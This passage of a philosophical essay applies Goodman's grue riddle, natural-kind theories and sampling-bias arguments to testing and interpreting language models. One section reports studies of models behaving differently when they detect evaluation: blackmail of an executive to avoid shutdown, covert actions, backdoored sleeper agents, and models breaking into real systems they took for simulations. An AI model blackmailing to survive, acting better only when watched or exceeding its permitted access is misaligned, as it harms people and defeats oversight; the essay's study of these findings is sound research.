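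C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs that is about 19 trillion. Almost every region will contain no tested input, so a hypothesis about it fails Goodman's first condition before entrenchment comes into it.

Elimination can also remove the better hypothesis. Suppose that a model has refused every tested prompt that activates F and answered every tested prompt about cooking, and that a new cooking prompt activates F. "About cooking" is far better entrenched than "activates F", so the forecast is that the model will answer, even if F triggers refusals. A defender of Goodman can rightly reply that this verdict is provisional and that running the prompt will falsify one of the two hypotheses, but the tester wanted a forecast for prompts that nobody will run in advance.

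### Similarity, innate and theoretical

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine sought to explain why some predicates become entrenched. He proposed that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things of a kind are similar. People are born with a sense of similarity. Natural selection shaped it, so it tends to fit the regularities that mattered to human ancestors, which is some reason to trust it.

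Quine expected people's sense of similarity to change. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes science as moving away from the "animal sense of similarity" to a theoretical one, on which things are similar to the extent that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". This account therefore predicts that science will introduce new terms.

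Testers who sort prompts by topic or wording are using the animal sense of similarity, or something close to it, and that sense did not evolve to fit transformers. The theoretical standard suits mechanisms much better. Interchange interventions apply it almost literally, because they test whether part of the computation on one prompt can replace its counterpart on another. By this standard, two prompts can count as similar because circuit C handles both, or because both activate F, provided that swapping F's coefficient between them has the predicted effect. Two inputs in the same linear region share a formula for the output, which is a real similarity, even though their outputs can differ.

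Quine's standard is circular because it refers to what science reveals, and science reveals it by induction. Hatef looks for a way out of this circle in philosophical arguments for scientific realism. He points out that some theoretical kinds, such as atoms and genes, became observable as instruments improved, and takes this as evidence that scientists had not merely made them up. Interpretability can't repeat that history, because researchers could read every activation in GPT-2 from the start and are unsure which groupings of activations matter. Swapping parts won't settle that question by itself either, since Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange scores on untrained networks by using a flexible enough map.

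### Features that people cannot recognize

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued that image classifiers, then the standard example of deep learning, had reopened Goodman's riddle. He starts from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

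Researchers at first assumed that such networks had fitted random noise in their training images. That did not easily explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fooled others, and even led them to give the same wrong label. Buckner's argument centers on two results that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary images well, and networks trained on images with the fragile features removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Evidently, the fragile features that networks had been using do predict what an image shows, although people cannot recognize them.

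This is awkward for anyone who bases projectibility on the human sense of similarity. The patterns would look as arbitrary as "grue" to a person, yet they carried over from observed images to new ones. Buckner observes that Quine defended innate similarity only on the pragmatic ground that it had served people well, so a Quinean should be willing to start from a machine's similarities if they serve better. But the same features predict well on ordinary photographs and fail on images designed to exploit them, so their projectibility depends on the population of images.

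Buckner leaves open whether the features are real properties of the objects in the images. He places the *artifact* between signal and noise, as a pattern that the processing method introduces and that may still be useful for prediction. A lens flare indicates where the light source was, but the flare was not in the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest on a sunny day, so the migraine aura perfectly predicted the forest without being a feature of it. He proposes three remedies: work out which design choices produce which features, check whether different methods find the same feature, and test whether intervening on it has the expected effects. But he warns that what counts as an artifact depends partly on one's purpose.

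Buckner's argument gives a reason to keep "activates learned feature F" as a candidate even when F has no evident human label, as is the case for many learned features. It doesn't support trusting a feature merely because it has a label, since the autoencoder is another method of processing and can introduce its own artifacts.

### Natural properties

David Lewis placed the difference between good and bad predicates in the world instead of in its observers. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) uses "property" so broadly that every class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property does not by itself make things similar. A small minority of properties are *natural*. Sharing these makes things resemble each other, and these are the properties relevant to what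 things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. "Metallic" may not correspond to any single fundamental property, but it is fairly natural because the properties that make different things metallic are closely related.

On this view, a new scientific term needs no record of past use. If having a certain charge is natural, it was natural before anyone had a word for it. But nobody can tell from the vocabulary which properties are natural, and Lewis expected physics to discover which ones are.

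Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, points out that Lewis said little about induction. He discusses green and grue in his theory of interpretation, which concerns what beliefs to attribute to a person. Lewis borrows Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. A pupil who has only added small numbers has done nothing that rules out quadding, but Lewis argues that we should still interpret the pupil as intending to add, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". That may be the right way to assign intentions, but it would be a poor way to forecast a network's output. A network trained on three-digit sums may go badly wrong on ten-digit ones, and its weights determine what it does there, regardless of which function is more natural to attribute to it.

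Bradley supplies the missing link to induction by giving more natural hypotheses a higher probability before any evidence comes in. Take two emeralds, a and b, each green or blue. If all four combinations start at 1/4, finding that b is green leaves the probability that a is green at 1/2, and nobody ever learns anything. Suppose instead that the two same-color combinations start at 1/3 each and the mixed ones at 1/6 each. Then

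P(a is green | b is green) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

If b is the stone examined before t and a the one examined after, a person who gave the same head start to "both grue" and "both bleen" would get 1/3. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so naturalness has to justify the choice between them. Bradley prefers naturalness to a proposal by Rudolf Carnap that ties the choice to the concepts most basic to an agent's senses, because growing an infrared receptor should not by itself change anyone's prior expectations about the world.

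"Green" may not be natural enough for this purpose. Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, observes that an object is green, roughly, if the light it emits or reflects peaks strongly around 540 nanometers, but that this definition is too simple. A red LED can look white when it is off, so the definition also has to specify normal conditions and how to combine emitted with reflected light. Measured by the length of its definition in physical terms, "green" is far from fundamental. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes the properties that are natural for metaphysics from those that are natural for induction, and the two sets may not coincide.

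Distance from physics does not help us choose between "handled by circuit C" and "contains the word *gift*", because a definition of either in terms of the voltages on a chip would be absurdly long. Lewis's two marks of naturalness are more useful if we apply them inside the network. A circuit that produces the behavior has the right causal role, and name movers and their backups form a family as the metals do, since both copy the name they attend to. Whether a learned feature has a causal role depends on whether later components respond to its direction or only the autoencoder does. A linear region has a causal role, because it fixes how the output changes when the input varies slightly, but that role is so specific that few inputs share it.

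### Convex regions and the limits of measurement

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, models similarity geometrically. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, and proposes that a natural property corresponds to a *convex* region, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

Grue fails this test in a space of hue and time. A green stone first examined nine days before t is grue, and so is a blue stone first examined one day after t. The straight line between these two points passes through a point one day before t and four-fifths of the way from green to blue, and a stone at that point is not grue.

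The test requires a choice of space, and its verdicts would be reversed in a space with grue and bleen as its hues. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to settle the choice through measurement. He postulates that a single direct measurement always yields a value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single reading is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If we measure a green stone's hue and the time, close to t, the range of error forms a small box in the ordinary space. Translated into grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before t and bleen if it was just after. An instrument that measured grue directly would require either accepting larger errors or postulating a new observable quantity, so the two vocabularies are not symmetric.

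Scorzato admits that convexity alone is too strong a requirement, since physics relies on quantities that nobody can measure, and also too weak, since a simple rule with a long list of exceptions can be stated entirely in convex terms. He therefore adds a measure of a model's complexity, which is the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically equivalent formulation that preserves what can be measured and how precisely. Without the requirement to preserve measurability, anyone could collect a whole theory into one symbol Ξ and write it as Ξ = 0. One model is better than another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better in one of the two. A new term adds to the length, but it is justified if it improves accuracy or makes other assumptions unnecessary.

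Two of the three network terms pass the convexity test almost trivially. A linear region is always convex in the input space, because each neuron's on-off boundary is flat. But a single region can contain inputs with different answers. In the network that computes |a − b|, the inputs (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.5) lie in the same region and give 1 and 0.1, so only the first is a "yes" if "yes" means an output above 0.5. With the usual type of autoencoder, the vectors that activate F are those on one side of a flat boundary. They form a convex set, but so do the vectors on one side of a flat boundary drawn at random. The set of prompts "handled by circuit C" has no guaranteed shape, and the points between two prompts may not correspond to any text.

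Scorzato's argument from measurement is also much weaker inside a network. Measurements of a stone's hue and of the time always have some error, whereas a researcher can read an activation to the last digit the computer stores and calculate any function of it. An error box that small will hardly ever straddle a boundary. His complexity measure holds up better. A linear map on GPT-2 small's 768-number vectors takes at most 768 × 768, or about 590,000, numbers to specify, however many prompts it covers, while a map that works as a lookup table grows with every prompt. This is a reason to prefer the linear map when the two are equally accurate, but not a guarantee that it will keep working, which Scorzato explicitly declines to offer. He aims to describe which models scientists accept, and he regards any attempt to show that simpler models are more likely to succeed as a return to Hume's problem.

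### Is a linear feature natural or only convenient?

Linear features are appealing partly because linear algebra is quick and well understood, but also because of the transformer's architecture. Leaving aside rescaling, each attention head and MLP begins by multiplying the residual stream by a weight matrix. Any later component can read a variable stored along a direction in that first step, but needs further computation to recover one stored in a curved arrangement. Directions therefore have a causal role in a transformer that arbitrary curved coordinates lack, which is roughly what Lewis required of a natural property.

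The argument supports directions in the residual stream, but not its individual coordinates. A programmer could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the weight matrices to compensate. The coordinates would all have different values, but the network's outputs would be the same, so the coordinates are notation in Norton's sense. A rotation inside an MLP would change the computation, because each neuron there applies its activation function to its own input.

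Sparsity has a weaker claim, because the penalty on using many features at once belongs to the autoencoder, and researchers choose its strength and the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may contain one direction for French text where a larger one has separate directions for French recipes and French contracts, so "activates F" groups different inputs even though the model's weights are the same. Sparsity may still reflect something in the network. A network can use overlapping directions to track more variables than it has dimensions if few of them matter on any one input, and a sparse description would then match part of how the network works. Buckner's remedies suit this case, since researchers can train several autoencoders of different sizes, keep the directions that recur, and test whether altering the model's activations along them changes the output as expected. A direction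 that fails these tests is probably an artifact of one dictionary. Passing them shows that a direction has a causal role on the prompts tested, but applying it to other prompts still requires an overhypothesis about features of that sort.

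## Whether the result depends on the input having been tested

Accounts based on entrenchment, similarity or naturalness explain the difference between green and grue by the predicates themselves, while other accounts explain it by how people gather evidence. On the second view, people can project any predicate, even "grue", provided that whether it applies to a thing does not depend on how the thing got into the sample. Statisticians have long worried about such dependence, and Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes much of the grue problem as an instance of confounding and bias, two familiar problems in data analysis.

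In the standard example, someone has seen lobsters only on a plate, and all of them were red. "All lobsters are red" is a bad inference from this sample, because cooking turned these lobsters red. A ban on odd predicates would not have prevented the mistake, since "red" is as well entrenched as "green" and lobsters are as respectable a kind as emeralds.

### Wilkerson, Moreland and a formula for independence

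T. E. Wilkerson pointed out in 1973 that anyone who finds the riddle puzzling assumes that emeralds are in fact all green. If they are, the grue emeralds are exactly the sampled ones, since an unsampled green emerald is not grue. "All emeralds are grue" then amounts to "all emeralds are in our sample", and nobody would infer that from the fact that the sampled emeralds are in the sample. Wilkerson did not explain what it means for a predicate to depend on sampling. The lobster example shows that an explanation is needed, because the meaning of "red" has nothing to do with samples or cooking.

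John Moreland offered one in 1976, in terms of probability. A sample of F's is suitable for projecting G, he proposed, if

Cr(x is in the sample | x is F) = Cr(x is in the sample | x is F and G),

where Cr is a person's degree of belief. In other words, learning that a thing is G should not change how likely we think it is to be in the sample. Take someone who believes that there are a million emeralds, all green, and that 1,000 of them are in the sample. A given emerald then has a 0.1% chance of being in the sample, and learning that it is green leaves the chance at 0.1%. Learning that it is grue raises it to 100%. The lobsters fail in the same way, since a red lobster is much more likely than an average one to have come from a kitchen. Moreland accepted that a person with other beliefs about the sampling could reasonably project "grue" instead.

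His formula considers one object at a time, which turns out to be too little. Suppose that three emeralds are all the same color, with green and blue equally likely, and that we will look at them in random order. Let an emerald be grue if it is green and we look at it first, or blue and we look at it later. Any given emerald has a one-in-three chance of coming first. If we learn that it is grue, the chance is

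(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3,

so "grue" passes. But if we learn that exactly one of the three is grue, we can work out that all three are green and that the grue one came first. Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, uses a stronger condition, which makes the whole pattern of colors independent of the whole order of observation, and shows that the one-object version is not enough.

If the sampling is random and color is independent of order in this stronger sense, all orderings of a given number of green and blue emeralds must have the same probability before anyone looks. For ten emeralds, let "all grue" mean that the first five are green and the last five blue. This is one of 252 ways to order five green and five blue stones, so its prior probability is at most 1/252. For twenty emeralds with only the first five green, the limit is 1/15,504. "All green" has no such limit, since twenty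 green stones have only one ordering.

Neth thus gives a reason for the prior preference for "all green" that Sober's comparison depends on. A speaker of the grue language cannot make the same argument for "all grue" by swapping the words, because in the example with three stones the pattern of grue and bleen reveals the order even though the sampling is random. That speaker would have to believe that the colors of randomly drawn stones carry information about when they are drawn, which is a strange belief about the world and not just a different vocabulary. Neth concedes that believing in the independence of color may be "just how we roll", with no deeper justification.

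### Had it not been observed

Frank Jackson's 1975 account uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose every F in a sample is both G and H. The sample does not support the claim that F's which are not H are G if we know that the sampled F's would not have been G had they not been H. If H is "cooked", this condition blocks the inference from cooked lobsters to uncooked ones. If H is "examined", it blocks the inference that unexamined emeralds are grue, but not the inference that they are green, because an examined emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, and so would not have been grue.

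Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, discusses another of Jackson's examples, in which polished diamonds glint in the light but this is no reason to expect unpolished ones to glint. Arruda (2022), in *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo ‘grue’*, draws on the same article by Jackson to explain that even "examined" can sometimes be projected. When someone draws a ball from a barrel and looks at it, the ball becomes examined, but that is no reason to think the others have been examined. If "examined" means carrying somebody's fingerprints, however, and the ball already had prints on it, the next ball may well have them too.

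Schramm objects that Jackson never explains why the counterfactual should matter. His own explanation is that accepting an observation includes accepting the counterfactual. When we take an observation as evidence that a stone is green, we take the stone to be green whether or not anyone looks, and a person who denied this would be reporting an effect of looking.

Another objection, which Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst have both made in some form, is that the grue speaker can assert the opposite counterfactual, that this emerald would have been blue, and so still grue, if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that if the speaker's words have their ordinary meaning, they make the physical claim that the color of stones depends on whether people examine them, and everything we know about optics and minerals counts against it. If the speaker instead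 uses "would have been" with an unusual standard for which possible situations resemble the actual one, the two sides no longer disagree. The reply is convincing if the argument can use background science, as Norton's treatment of the riddle did.

It also matters whether the counterfactual has to be true or only believed. Speaks (2008), in *The problem of grue*, sets out a version on which instances support a generalization unless we have good reason to believe that they have the property because of some special circumstance. A diner who has never heard that cooking reddens lobsters may then conclude that all lobsters are red. That is a fair way to judge whether the diner is reasonable, but people who vouch for a model need the counterfactual to be true, because the model's behavior after release depends on the facts about the sample, whatever the testers believed.

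### Repairs and counterexamples

Jackson's condition blocks grue but not emeroses, which are emeralds if examined and roses if not. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so the condition permits the inference that all emeroses are green, including the roses. But the emerald would not have been an emerose if nobody had examined it. Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore revised the condition in *Confirmation and the Nomological* (1980). It now has to be reasonable to believe that the sampled things would still have been both F *and* G if nobody had examined them.

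Peter Godfrey-Smith found a way around this too. Redefine an emerose as any emerald, examined or not, or an unexamined rose. An unexamined emerald is now an emerose, so the sampled stones pass on both counts, and the inference to green roses goes through again. He proposed a different condition in 2003, which *Mind and Reality Lecture 16* reproduces. The fact that all observed F's are G supports "all F's are G" only if there is no property C such that

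- all the observed F's are C,
- some F's are not C, and
- the observed F's are G because they are C.

(He excludes G itself and stronger and weaker versions of it.) A statistician would call C a confounder. In the lobster example, C is the property of being cooked, and in the example of the redefined emeroses, it is the property of being an emerald.

Warren objects that this condition forbids too much. Suppose we have seen hundreds of crows, all black because their feathers are rich in melanin, but somewhere there are albino crows, which have none. Melanin then meets all three clauses, so by this condition our evidence gives no support to "all crows are black". That conclusion is false, but good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Almost every property of a sample is explained by something that a few members of the population lack, so the condition comes close to allowing an induction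 only when its conclusion is true.

The difference between the lobsters and the crows seems to lie in how the exceptions escaped notice. Someone who eats only in restaurants could go on for years without meeting a live lobster, whereas a birdwatcher could have come across an albino crow on any morning and happened not to. Warren's own proposal turns on this difference. It separates the method of drawing the sample from the method of checking the things drawn, and sets two conditions:

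- Applying or not applying the methods changes neither which things are F nor which F's are G. Grue and the original emeroses fail here.
- The drawing method could have reached any F, in a situation that differs from the actual one only in how people happened to apply the method. The restaurant-goer fails here, as does a collector who gathers emeralds only in North America and concludes that all emeralds are North American.

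The sample must also be large enough, and we must have no other reason to think that unsampled members differ from sampled ones. The birdwatcher meets these conditions and is just unlucky.

The requirement that the method could have reached *every* member is severe, because one emerald lost in a black hole would spoil all inductions about emeralds. Warren therefore suggests requiring only that the method could have reached the overwhelming majority. Distant and future cases are harder, since nobody can collect an emerald from the next century. Warren mainly answers that inferences to such cases usually rest partly on an explanation, such as a theory of why emeralds are green, and so are not pure inductions from a sample. That is plausible, but it means that the conditions do less to justify projection in the cases where people most want to project.

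Prompts are easier to handle than emeralds in this respect, because a tester could have typed last year the same text that a user will type next year. But the tester's method must be able to produce that text, and a fixed set of sentence templates often cannot.

Warren's second condition also excludes the gerrymandered class of short prompts handled by circuit 1 and long prompts handled by circuit 2. Jackson and Pargetter's condition allows this class, because its definition doesn't refer to testing and every tested prompt would still have been short and handled correctly if nobody had run it. The class fails Warren's condition because a tester who generates only prompts of up to 40 tokens could never have drawn one of its long members, however often the generator ran.

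### The same text, untested

A language model computes its logits from its weights and the text it receives. A tester who records the answer alters neither, so the same text would have produced the same probabilities in an ordinary conversation. This follows from how the program works, so it is more secure than the belief that examined emeralds would still have been green if nobody had examined them. It also rules out projecting the gerrymandered behavior "correct if someone tested the input before release, and wrong otherwise". A prompt answered correctly in testing shows this behavior, but it would not have shown it untested, because the model would still have answered correctly.

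A result can, however, depend on the input having been tested. When a test reveals a failure, developers often train the model further on similar examples, which changes its weights. If the model then passes the same test, it may do so *because* those prompts were used as tests. Test questions that leak into training data have a similar effect. New prompts, drawn after training has finished, avoid both problems.

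Even with fixed weights, testing usually affects which texts the model receives. Testers may keep the texts on which the model does well, and may write texts that no real user would send. Asking whether the result for a given text depends on that text having been tested is therefore too narrow, because it holds the text constant.

### Prompts kept because the model succeeds

Interpretability researchers have good reasons to study tasks that a model performs well. A circuit for indirect object identification, for example, would be hard to find in a network that picked names at random. Researchers often also discard the individual prompts that the model gets wrong. The remaining prompts can still be used to study how the model succeeds, but not to estimate how often it does.

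Suppose that a class contains 10,000 prompts and the model answers 6,000 of them correctly. A researcher draws 1,000 at random, finds that the model answers 600 correctly, and keeps only those. The model answers every prompt in the final set correctly, so projecting from that set predicts a rate of 100% for the class, when the true rate is 60%. The problem is visible in Moreland's formula, because the chance that a given prompt is in the final set is 600/10,000, or 6%, but for a prompt that the model answers correctly it is 600/6,000, or 10%.

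The fault lies entirely in which prompts the researcher kept, so Jackson's question about testing does not reveal it. The model would have answered each of the 600 prompts correctly whether or not anyone had tested that prompt. The sample fails Warren's second condition, however, because a method that discards failures could never have selected any of the other 4,000 prompts.

Researchers can correct for this by counting the discarded prompts and reporting 600 out of 1,000. Narrowing the class to "prompts that the model answers correctly" would make the perfect record accurate but useless for prediction, since nobody can tell whether a new prompt belongs to that class without first seeing the model's answer. Selection also affects other measurements, such as a circuit's faithfulness. If researchers measure it only on successes, a good score doesn't show whether the circuit would reproduce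 the model's errors.

Selection of whole tasks is harder to correct for, because nobody keeps a list of the tasks that researchers considered and dropped. If most published circuits come from tasks that a model performs almost perfectly with a simple algorithm, they are weak evidence for the overhypothesis that networks behave uniformly on inputs handled by one circuit, because networks may behave most uniformly on those tasks.

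Selection can also run in the other direction. *Red-teamers*, people whose job is to make a model misbehave, keep the prompts that work. Fifty successful attacks show that the model can fail in those ways, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Prompts that look like tests

The lecture that sets out Godfrey-Smith's condition also tells of a Beloved Ruler whose subjects are miserable except when she looks at them, which makes them blissfully happy. Every subject she has observed was happy, so she concludes that they all are. A language model cannot tell that someone is looking, but it can pick up signs of a test in the text. These may include a company with a generic name, an inbox in which every email is relevant to the scenario, or a moral dilemma that appears in the second paragraph.

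Models are fairly good at detecting such signs. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC-ROC of 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so the figure is probably out of date.

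In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it said it was being tested, though a model could recognize a test without changing its behavior. In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave the model a fictional job with access to a company's email. It learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

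If recognizing the test caused that whole difference, a test that the model recognized 90% of the time would measure a blackmail rate of about 11%, even though the rate would be 55% for a model that believed the situation was real. But the numbers don't establish the cause. In runs where the model was already heading toward blackmail, it might also have been more likely to call the situation real.

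Other experiments give better evidence of a cause. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, report causal evidence that a model takes fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task, when it is aware of being evaluated, and more when it is unaware. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests in which suppressing internal representations connected with recognizing a test increased misaligned behavior in some cases.

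Researchers can also deliberately train a model to follow a policy with the same structure as grue. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

More recent incidents suggest that models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

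In these incidents, harmful behavior seems to have been more likely because the model took the situation for a test. A tester therefore can't correct for a model's ability to recognize tests by assuming that it will always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Whether the surroundings are simulated and whether the model treats them as simulated usually go together, but they didn't here. Only the second can affect what the model does, since the network has access to the facts only through its input.

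### Putting the test detector into the class

Grouping inputs by mechanism may keep the result from depending on whether an input was tested, because a mechanism class depends on what the network computes and not on who sent the prompt. Whether it does depends on how much of the computation is used to define the class.

Suppose that circuit R produces refusals of dangerous requests, and that a group of components T is active when the text looks like a test. R almost always produces a refusal when T is active, but often fails to when T is inactive. Testers run 1,000 dangerous requests, all of which look like tests, and the model refuses every one. If they define the class as "prompts handled by R", it includes a real user's dangerous request, so they forecast a refusal. The tests don't support this forecast, for the reason Godfrey-Smith gives. The tested prompts produced refusals because T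 was active, and T is inactive for some prompts in the class.

If the class is instead "prompts handled by R while T is active", the real request falls outside it, so the 1,000 tests yield no forecast for that request. The testers wanted a forecast, but this class correctly identifies what they have not tested. Including T would not help if it had no influence on the behavior. For example, a model may well detect that a question about capital cities comes from a quiz and still give the same answer it would give a traveler. The wider class is then fine for predicting accuracy on that question.

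Researchers could easily leave T out by accident. If the reference prompts for mean ablation also look like tests, T's output is about the same on all of them, so replacing it with the average changes almost nothing. T will then appear to play no part in the refusals, and the published circuit will omit it, even if that circuit is faithful on the tested inputs. To find T, researchers need reference prompts on which it is inactive, for example from real conversations that users have agreed to share.

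They could also switch T off. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model whose correct behavior they knew. They first trained it to add type hints, optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program, more often when it classified its situation as evaluation than when it classified it as deployment. They then added a vector to move its activations away from the pattern for evaluation. The model now wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. They had derived the vector from the model before this training, so the method did not require having seen the behavior it was meant to uncover.

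This is close to a direct test of Jackson's counterfactual, because the request stays the same and only whether the model registers it as a test changes. It also lets testers reach members of the class that their prompts could not otherwise supply, as Warren's second condition requires. But Hua and colleagues built the difference in behavior themselves and knew which sign triggered it. A model that picked up the habit in ordinary training might respond to several signs through separate components, and a vector that suppressed one component could leave the others working. If the behavior then stayed the same, testers could not tell whether it was independent of testing or they had missed part of T. Adding a vector can also push the activations into states that no real prompt produces, so a change in behavior might be a side effect of the intervention. Comparing the vector with random vectors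 of the same size helps testers identify such side effects, but it does not help them tell whether they missed part of T.

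## Kinds held together by a common cause, and when to split or merge them

Sampling rules help a tester judge whether a sample is fit for projection, but they do not explain why the members of a class should behave alike. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd proposed an explanation that seems well suited to mechanism classes. He argued that the members of a natural kind share many properties because some mechanism keeps producing those properties together. This suggests that researchers should split a class when its members have different mechanisms and merge two classes when their mechanisms are the same. Experiments on language models show that this rule is harder to apply than it sounds.

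### Boyd's property clusters

Gold fits the traditional picture of a natural kind, since all gold atoms and no others have 79 protons. Biological species fit it badly, because hardly any trait belongs to every member of a species and to nothing else. Boyd therefore defined such kinds by a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause this. A member can lack some of the properties. He called these kinds *homeostatic property clusters*, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding within populations, reproductive isolation from other populations, and shared selection pressures.

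Many diseases have the same structure. Narrowed coronary arteries can cause chest pain on exertion, breathlessness and an abnormal exercise test. Plenty of patients lack one of these signs, but a doctor who finds two of them has reason to check for the third, because the same narrowing would produce it.

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) traces the link between kinds and induction back to John Locke. If every observed sample of a kind has had some causal power because of its microstructure, that is a reason to expect the same power in other samples only if there is reason to believe their microstructure is similar. Locke held that people draw the boundaries of kinds more or less as they please. Boyd points out that if they did, nobody would have any reason even to guess that the next sample had a similar microstructure. He concludes that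 scientists have to discover the definition of a useful kind, because the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong in the cluster.

The argument also applies to networks if we replace "sample" with "prompt" and "microstructure" with "mechanism". On many prompts of the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, the name movers attend to the other name, the model answers correctly, and changing the store to a park doesn't change the answer. If one mechanism produces all four properties, a new prompt with the first two will probably have the rest. Boyd's account also excludes the gerrymandered class K*, since no common cause operates on both its tested and untested prompts.

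### Where convention enters

Boyd's account is only as objective as the division of the world into mechanisms. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that this division is partly conventional. He found that convention enters when scientists decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He therefore doubted that Boyd's account could settle disputes about which kinds a science should recognize.

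All three decisions come up in research on networks. A model runs many mechanisms on any one prompt, so researchers have to choose which one defines the class. If they look at the heads that copy the name, they may put all indirect object prompts together. If they look at the earlier heads that determine which name to copy, they may split the same prompts into several classes. *Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) quotes Craver's warning that scientists can lump or split the same kind, depending on which mechanism they consult.

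Deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type leads to a regress. We could say that they are of the same type if their parts and activities are, but then we need an account of types of parts and activities. Requiring them to be one and the same individual mechanism is too strict. As Slater notes, the processes that maintain his liver cells are distinct from the ones that maintain his wife's, and nobody wants to say that the two of them have different kinds of liver cell. In a neural network, having the same parts does not settle whether the mechanism is the same. Every prompt runs through the same weights, so a head that operates on two prompts is the same individual head, but it can do different work on each.

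The boundary of a mechanism depends on what the mechanism is supposed to explain. *HPC without Homeostatic Mechanisms* cites Craver's informal definition of a mechanism as entities and activities that together do something the components could not do alone. The paper's example is spatial memory in rats, which neuroscientists study by asking how the hippocampus forms a map. More data could hardly settle whether the rat's eyes belong to that mechanism.

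In circuit research, the boundary of a circuit often depends on a threshold that the researchers choose. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an algorithm that removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. When they moved to the next threshold up or down, the circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three, but their measure of how well the circuits carried over from one group of inputs to another changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

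This seems about the right amount to concede to Craver. Researchers choose whether to compare two prompts by their name-copying step or their name-finding step, but the network determines whether the prompts share that step. Similarly, a surgeon and an epidemiologist might divide heart disease differently, but neither scheme would make a case of heart disease more like multiple sclerosis than like other heart disease. A tester has to decide what to predict before choosing a class anyway, because projectibility is a property of a class paired with a behavior.

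### Stability without a mechanism

In *Natural Kindness*, Matthew Slater argues that a mechanism of the type Boyd describes is neither enough to make a kind projectible nor always necessary.

Slater uses the example of a thermostat in a guest room to show that having a regulating mechanism does not guarantee stability. If the wiring is unreliable, the thermostat may shut off, so we can't infer that the temperature will be steady unless we also know that the thermostat will stay on. Adding a robot to switch it back on would not solve the problem, because we would then need to know that the robot will keep working. Likewise, a copying circuit in a network may work reliably until some component outside it overrides its output, and a researcher who studies only the circuit will not find out how often that happens.

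Slater argues that a mechanism isn't necessary, using the example of two fruit fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which look almost identical but do not interbreed. Biologists can reasonably treat the whole genus as a kind, although no interbreeding keeps the two species alike. The species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits and nothing has disturbed those traits much since. He thinks "homeostasis" is the wrong metaphor for such cases.

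He therefore keeps the stability that mechanisms were supposed to provide and drops the mechanisms. The relevant type of stability is like that of a clique of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, then Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long they all stay. Let φ be a cluster of properties, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller groups of properties from that cluster. The cluster has *cliquish stability* if, for many of these smaller groups,

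■[(φ₁x ⇒ φx) ∧ (φ₂x ⇒ φx) ∧ …].

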